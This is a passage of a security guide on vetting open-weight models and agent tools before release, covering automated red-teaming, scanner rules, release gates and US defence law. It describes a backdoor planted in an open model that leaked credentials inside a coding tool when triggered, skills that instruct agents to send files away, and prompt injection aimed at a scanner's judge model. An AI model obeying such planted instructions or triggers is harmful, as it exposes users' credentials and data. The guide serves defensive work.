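Supporters of automated testing value it mainly because it is easy to repeat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's argument that garak covers far more scenarios than people could test by hand and can run again as a model changes. NVIDIA calls it a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". Microsoft's red team says in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that PyRIT let it move from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation.

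Repeating a test on a new model version can show that it is easier to attack than the previous one. One-shot persuasion succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 7.6% against Claude Fable 5.1. A company that skipped the second test because it assumed the newer version was at least as safe would have missed this increase. The testers also found that Fable 5.1 refused fewer requests. This explained much of a smaller rise in the success rate of another type of attack, but not the rise for persuasion.

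An imperfect judge matters less for this purpose. With the sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% used earlier, a true rise from 2% to 10% would appear as one from 6.7% to 13.5%. Both scores are too high, but the company would still see that the new version is worse, provided the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both versions.

Critics object that companies use the scores to claim more than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave NVIDIA 0% for open-ended testing by outsiders, because a scanner that collects known attacks doesn't replace experts who look for new kinds of risk. Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 defences supports the objection more strongly, since most of the defences had good scores before anyone attacked them seriously.

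Kaur suggests judging a test by how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. The same increase would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the example with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If an attack breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure doesn't change the odds, despite its high success rate. These figures are illustrative. To calculate them for a real product, a buyer would need results on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

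Automated testing is useful as a regression check, but a low score does not prove that a model is safe. A confirmed failure is more useful than either kind of score. If a person verifies that the shop's assistant refunded an ineligible order, the shop has a problem to fix, whatever the judge's error rate.

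## Turning checks into release rules

After scanning a model, verifying its signature and testing it with attacks, a company may have dozens of results and must decide which of them should stop the release. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that automates part of this decision, and its documentation describes the rules in detail.

### A rule set for each source of models

Palo Alto Networks arranges its rules in security groups, each covering one source of models, such as Hugging Face or the customer's own storage. The customer can set each rule in a group to block a model, warn about it or do nothing. The company advises having at least two groups, one for outside models and one for internal models.

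Palo Alto Networks documents 12 rules:

| Rule | When a model fails | Default list or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Load Time Code Execution | Code runs as the model loads | – |
| Runtime Code Execution | Code runs during inference | – |
| Suspicious Model Components | A component could allow an attack later | Allows all unknown components or none |
| Known Framework Operators | The model uses non-standard operations | Allows all unknown operations or none |
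| Model Architecture Backdoor | The computation graph has a parallel path | – |
| Approved File Format | The format is not on the list | Safetensors and its index files, JSON, YAML |
| Approved Location | The storage address is not on the list | Amazon and Google cloud storage, local root directory |
| License Exists | The model has no licence | Hugging Face only |
| License Is Valid For Use | The licence is not on the list | Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD 3; Hugging Face only |
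| Organization Verified | Hugging Face has not verified the publisher | Hugging Face only |
| Model Is Blocked | The customer has banned the model | Empty list; Hugging Face only |
| Organization Is Blocked | The customer has banned the publisher | Empty list; Hugging Face only |

The last five rules depend on information from Hugging Face. If a company copies a model into its own storage and scans only the copy, nobody checks the licence or the publisher. The company should scan the version on Hugging Face first, then scan the copy under the rules for internal models.

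Some defaults are too broad. The location rule accepts any address in Amazon's or Google's cloud storage, including a stranger's bucket. It also accepts the root directory, which contains every file on a local disk. Customers should replace these entries with the few folders they use.

The format rule is stricter, but a file in an approved format can still be unsafe. Palo Alto Networks' examples of code that runs when a model is loaded include safetensors models with a malicious configuration file. Release checks therefore need both the format rule and the code rules.

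Two rules don't allow individual exceptions. If a company trusts one custom operation, it has to allow every unknown operation in that group. It would be safer to create a separate group for the model that needs the exception.

It makes sense to block on both code-execution rules from the first day, because a payload can do damage the first time somebody uses the file. The publisher rule is harder to set. It would stop a "facebook-llama" account that imitates the real meta-llama, but also exclude many honest researchers who have never applied for verification. A research team might settle for a warning where a production team would block.

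### Reading a failed result

The documentation includes a sample result for a GGUF file with two violations:

| Field | First violation | Second violation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue` | GGUF is not an approved format | The template contains `__class__` and "will execute remote code" | The finding in words |
| `threat` | UNAPPROVED_FORMATS | PAIT-GGUF-101 | The vendor's code for the type of problem |
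| `operator` | Empty | `__class__` | The instruction that triggered the finding |
| `module` | Empty | Empty | The Python module involved, if any |
| `file` | retr0reg.gguf | retr0reg.gguf | The file, with its folder |
| `hash` | f59ad9c6… | f59ad9c6… | A fingerprint of the file |
| `threat_description` | The group does not allow this format | The template can run arbitrary code | A general description of the problem |
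| `policy_name` | Approved File Format | Load Time Code Execution | The rule that the file broke |
| `policy_instance_uuid` | 34ef1ddc… | 09780b9f… | The number of that rule in this group |
| `remediation` | Use an approved format | Use a format that can't run code | Suggested fix |

The overall outcome, FAIL, appears above the violations, along with a count of one critical and one medium problem. The violations have no severity field, so the reader has to infer that the template is the critical one. The result also contains `http_status_code: 200`, which means only that the scanner's server answered the request successfully, so a release script that checked only for 200 would approve this file.

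In Python, `__class__` gives access to an object's type, which an attacker can use to reach functions that run commands. A chat template has little reason to use it, so blocking the file is sensible. But "will execute" is too strong, because whether the code runs depends on the program that fills in the template. Palo Alto Networks also classes this threat as load-time execution, although such a template typically runs during inference. A customer who set only the runtime rule to block could therefore let the file through.

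The hash in the sample has 40 characters, so it can't be a SHA-256 hash, which has 64. A company that signs models with SHA-256 should record its own hash beside the result so that it can match the result to the signed model. A release script should also compare file names, because in the sample the request is for unsafe_model.pkl but the reply describes a GGUF file. This mismatch is harmless in documentation, but in a real release it would mean that someone was about to approve one model based on the results for another.

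### When a scan fails to run

A scan can crash, time out or skip a file it can't read. None of these outcomes shows that the model is safe, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. Liu and colleagues found that some malformed files stop a scanner but still load on the victim's computer. If a failed scan counts as a pass, an attacker can crash the scanner instead of hiding the payload.

A scan that fails to finish is mild evidence that the model is malicious. Suppose a company scans 1,001 models, one of which is malicious and built to crash the scanner. If 5% of the scans of the 1,000 harmless models fail by accident, 51 scans fail in total. A model whose scan failed is then about 20 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random from all 1,001.

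Palo Alto Networks documents the fields that another program can read after a scan. A careful release gate would check several of them:

| Field | What the gate should require |
|---|---|
| Overall outcome | ALLOWED |
| Error code | Empty |
| Files skipped | None, or a written reason for each |
| Result of each blocking rule | PASSED, not FAILED or ERROR |
| Number of rules enabled | The number in the company's approved settings |
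| Scanner version | One that the company still accepts |

The gate should release a model only when the scan outcome is ALLOWED. The scan runs in the background and its outcome is PENDING until it finishes, so a script that stops a release only on BLOCKED would release a model before the scan was over. The sample result also uses FAIL where the fields above use BLOCKED, so a script that checks for only one of these words would miss the other.

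The gate also needs a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, after which it holds the model and notifies a named person. It should record "not scanned" separately from "malicious". Otherwise staff will see many supposed threats that turn out to be crashed scans, and will learn to approve flagged models without investigating.

### One model from download to retest

Suppose the shop from the earlier sections stops renting a model for its refund assistant and downloads an open-weight model with eight billion weights, stored in PyTorch's pickle-based format.

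| Step | Who decides | Evidence kept | After an error, skipped file or timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download into quarantine | The security team approves the source | Address, exact version, hash of every file | Delete the partial download and start again |
| Verify the publisher | The security team | Signature, expected signer, source of the signer's name | Hold the model until the check runs; reject it if the signature is invalid |
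| Scan | The rules, with a person reviewing warnings | Full result, rule settings, scanner version | Hold the model, scan once more, then inspect by hand |
| Convert to safetensors | A machine-learning engineer | Hashes before and after, comparison of the tensors | Discard the output and wipe the machine |
| Fine-tune | The product team, after the data's owner agrees | Hashes of the data and parent model, training settings | Discard the unfinished version, or resume from a checkpoint with a known hash |
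| Sign the new version | The engineer responsible for the build | Signed manifest, link to the parent model | Stop; testers accept only signed versions |
| Run adversarial tests | The security team, using limits set in advance | Prompts, responses, tool calls, verdicts, judge version | Run the attack again; an unresolved one blocks release |
| Release | The product's owner, if no blocking finding is open | Approval for one exact hash, any exceptions | Keep the previous version running |
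| Retest after an update | The security team | New results beside the old ones | Return to the last approved version |

The quarantine machine holds no customer data or passwords and connects only to the download site. The shop checks the signature there before anyone loads the model.

This order follows advice in a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on open-weight models, which *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced on 16 October. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because tests show how a model behaves but not which model it is. Under this advice, a company need not reject an unsigned model, but it should record the model's integrity as an open risk, which somebody must then accept or refuse.

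The default format rule blocks pickle, but the shop can't convert the model without opening the pickle file. It can solve this with two security groups. The quarantine group warns about the pickle format but blocks hidden code, and the production group blocks both. Suppose the scan finds no hidden code but skips README.md and a script named load_model.py. Only the script matters, so an engineer reads it, finds that an established library can do the same job, and deletes the script.

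The engineer then converts the weights on the isolated machine, using PyTorch in weights-only mode. Conversion should copy every number exactly, so a program can check the result by comparing the names, shapes and values of all the tensors in the two files. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file, so the shop keeps the signed original and can repeat the conversion if a question comes up later.

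Fine-tuning comes before the adversarial tests because it can undo the model's safety training. Markovic reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it worse at its tasks, so the shop's ordinary quality tests would not reveal the problem. If the shop plans to run a quantized version, it should also quantize before signing and testing.

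The signature at this stage identifies the version but does not approve it. If testers find a problem and engineers retrain the model, the retrained model is a new version with a new signature and no test results. The release gate must therefore require both a valid signature and an approval for the same hash.

Suppose the shop runs 500 attacks. Twenty time out, and none of the other 480 succeeds. A report that leaves out the timeouts would show a success rate of 0%, but if all 20 would have worked, the true rate is 4%. The testers rerun those 20 and investigate any that still time out, because an attack that makes the assistant run indefinitely is a problem even if it never produces a refund.

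A model can pass the checks and still contain a backdoor. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant one in a small open model. When the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool and encountered the trigger, it leaked project credentials. The shop should therefore release the assistant only if its permissions are limited.

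At release, the product's owner may want an exception, for example because a licence warning is still open. The shop allows this only if someone outside the product team signs the exception and it has an expiry date. Exceptions without a date tend to become the policy in practice. The evidence also has to be hard to alter afterwards. In October, JFrog (2026) announced a feature that produces signed compliance evidence for every release.

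How much the shop repeats after an update depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The publisher issues new weights | Everything |
| The shop fine-tunes the model again | Everything from fine-tuning onwards |
| A new system prompt, filter or tool | Adversarial tests |
| A new version of the library that loads the model | Loading in isolation, then adversarial tests |
| A new version of the scanner | Scans of all models in service |

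The last row is easy to forget because the model hasn't changed. A model that passed a scan in March may contain a payload that the scanner couldn't detect until it was updated in September.

### What guidance and law ask for

The eight governments' guidance comes closest to describing this whole process. New Zealand's NCSC dates this revised version 6 March 2026. Its listed additions include testing models' performance to verify that they behave as expected. The agencies ask for quarantine only for outside data. For models, they recommend validation "at the point of retrieval" and continuous monitoring. They also tell organisations to require an AI bill of materials and, where possible, to use formats that can't run code.

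This is advice, and the agencies let each organisation decide which measures come first. Their claim that safe formats rarely have significant downsides is perhaps too optimistic, and developers who still depend on pickle would disagree with it.

US law goes further, but only for the military and its suppliers. Four sections of the defence policy act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, are relevant:

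| Section | What it requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A Pentagon-wide security policy for AI | 180 days after enactment, or 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires, which contractors must then follow | None for the framework; a progress report after 180 days |
| 1532 | A ban on AI from certain countries and companies | – |
| 1533 | A framework for assessing AI models | June 2027 |

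Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the policy to address "model serialization attacks", a term that covers hidden code in pickle files (AGORA database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). It also lists tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks, and calls for standards for testing and auditing. It doesn't specify a scanner or set a maximum attack success rate.

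Section 1513 matters more to private companies. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) shows that it covers firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a Pentagon contract, and that it counts model weights and training data as part of the system. The Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against the slowdown in development. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the requirements will apply to contractors through the Pentagon's purchasing rules and its cyber-security certification programme. Until those rules exist, a contractor can't know exactly which evidence it will need, but hashes, scan results and test records are a reasonable guess.

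According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1532 names the Chinese developer DeepSeek and also applies to contractors, with waivers for purposes such as research. A contractor could enter DeepSeek in the Organization Is Blocked rule, but that rule checks only who published a model, so it would miss a copy that someone else had renamed and uploaded. Catching such copies requires a record of each model's ancestry. Section 1533 requires the assessment framework to include testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

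A shop with no Pentagon contract has no duties under these sections.

### Agent skills and tool servers

Companies that release AI agents also have to check agent skills and tool servers. An agent skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads to learn a task. A tool server is a program that lets an agent use other systems, such as a database or an email account. Most tool servers follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

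A malicious skill may contain no code, only a plain English instruction for the agent to send a file to a certain address, which a pickle scanner would not detect. *JFrog launches local AI security for developer laptops* (Sugue, 2026) reports that JFrog counted 969 malicious skills in its 2026 report on software supply chains, almost twice the 495 malicious models it counted on Hugging Face.

JFrog's October 2026 release searches developers' laptops for skills, plugins and MCP servers, which can arrive there without passing through the developers' company registry. The search runs on the laptop and sends only metadata and a risk assessment to JFrog's platform. Security staff can then compare what is installed with what their company has approved. JFrog's *AI Supply Chain* also describes scanning skills and servers before entry and setting policies for which tools an agent may use.

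JFrog uses a language model to judge the content of a skill, and customers can supply their own account with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Sugue reports that customers who host JFrog's software themselves must do so. The skills and prompts then go to the chosen model without passing through JFrog. This gives a bank more control over its data, but even if it hosts the software itself, its skills and prompts still go to the model provider.

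Snyk, another security company, sells a competing product. SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026) reports Snyk's own findings that one in 12 developers with MCP servers had critical security issues and that nearly a quarter of the companies helping it develop the product had skills that referred to outside dependencies. Such a skill can pass a scan and later behave differently if its author changes the file it refers to. A remote tool server has the same weakness, since its owner can replace the program at any time. A company can hash and sign a skill with no outside dependencies, but for a remote server it has to limit what the agent may do.

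The best public error figures are for AI-Infra-Guard, a free scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Zorz (2026) reports that Tencent tested it on 5,520 human-labelled samples. It wrongly flagged between 1.20% and 18.67% of clean skills, depending on which language model judged them. At those rates, a company with 200 clean skills would get between about 2 and 37 false alarms.

At the higher rate, the scanner flags 18.67% of clean skills. Zorz understates the problem by treating this as the share of flags that are wrong, writing that nearly one flag in five wastes somebody's time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 skills are malicious and the scanner catches them all. At the higher rate it also flags about 185 clean ones, so 95% of its flags are false. At the lower rate it flags 12 clean ones, so about half of its flags are false. Choosing the judging model may therefore matter more than choosing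 the scanner.

The skill's author can also use prompt injection against the scanner's language model. Tencent's developers now mark the file's text as data to analyse, and told Zorz that this is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". The free version also has no login, though it holds the access keys for every model it tests. Anyone who installs it should put it behind a firewall and a separate login.

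### What to test before buying

A buyer can learn a lot in a few days with a trial copy and a folder of files:

| Test | What to do | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known-bad samples | Scan harmless test payloads in several formats and packages, including a broken pickle and a GGUF template | The product flags each one and names the right file |
| The company's own clean models | Scan the models already in service | Few alarms, each with an explanation an engineer can check |
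| Unsupported formats | Scan a file type missing from the vendor's list, and a supported type with the wrong extension | A clear "not scanned", never a pass |
| Behaviour offline | Disconnect the network before a scan, then during one | A full result or an error |
| Export of results | Download everything and read it with another program | All findings, with hashes, rule settings and versions |

Buyers should make some of the known-bad samples themselves, because a vendor may have tuned its product to the public ones. The "hello world" pickle is a good start, since it harmlessly shows that a file can run code. Buyers who plan to scan skills should add a skill with hidden instructions in plain English.

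A small set of clean models gives only a rough estimate of the product's false positive rate. If the product flags none of 100 clean models, the true rate could still be about 3%. The set should also be typical of the models the company uses, including any that rely on unusual libraries.

The offline test should include the release gate as well as the scanner. The buyer can cut the connection halfway through a scan and see whether the model goes live. The buyer can also check what happens when a single blocking rule returns ERROR and the others pass.

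Export problems often appear only with large results. Palo Alto Networks' command for listing violations returns 50 by default and gives the total separately, so a script that makes only one request for a model with 80 violations would miss 30. A buyer should therefore test with a sample that has more findings than fit on one page and check that the export includes them all.
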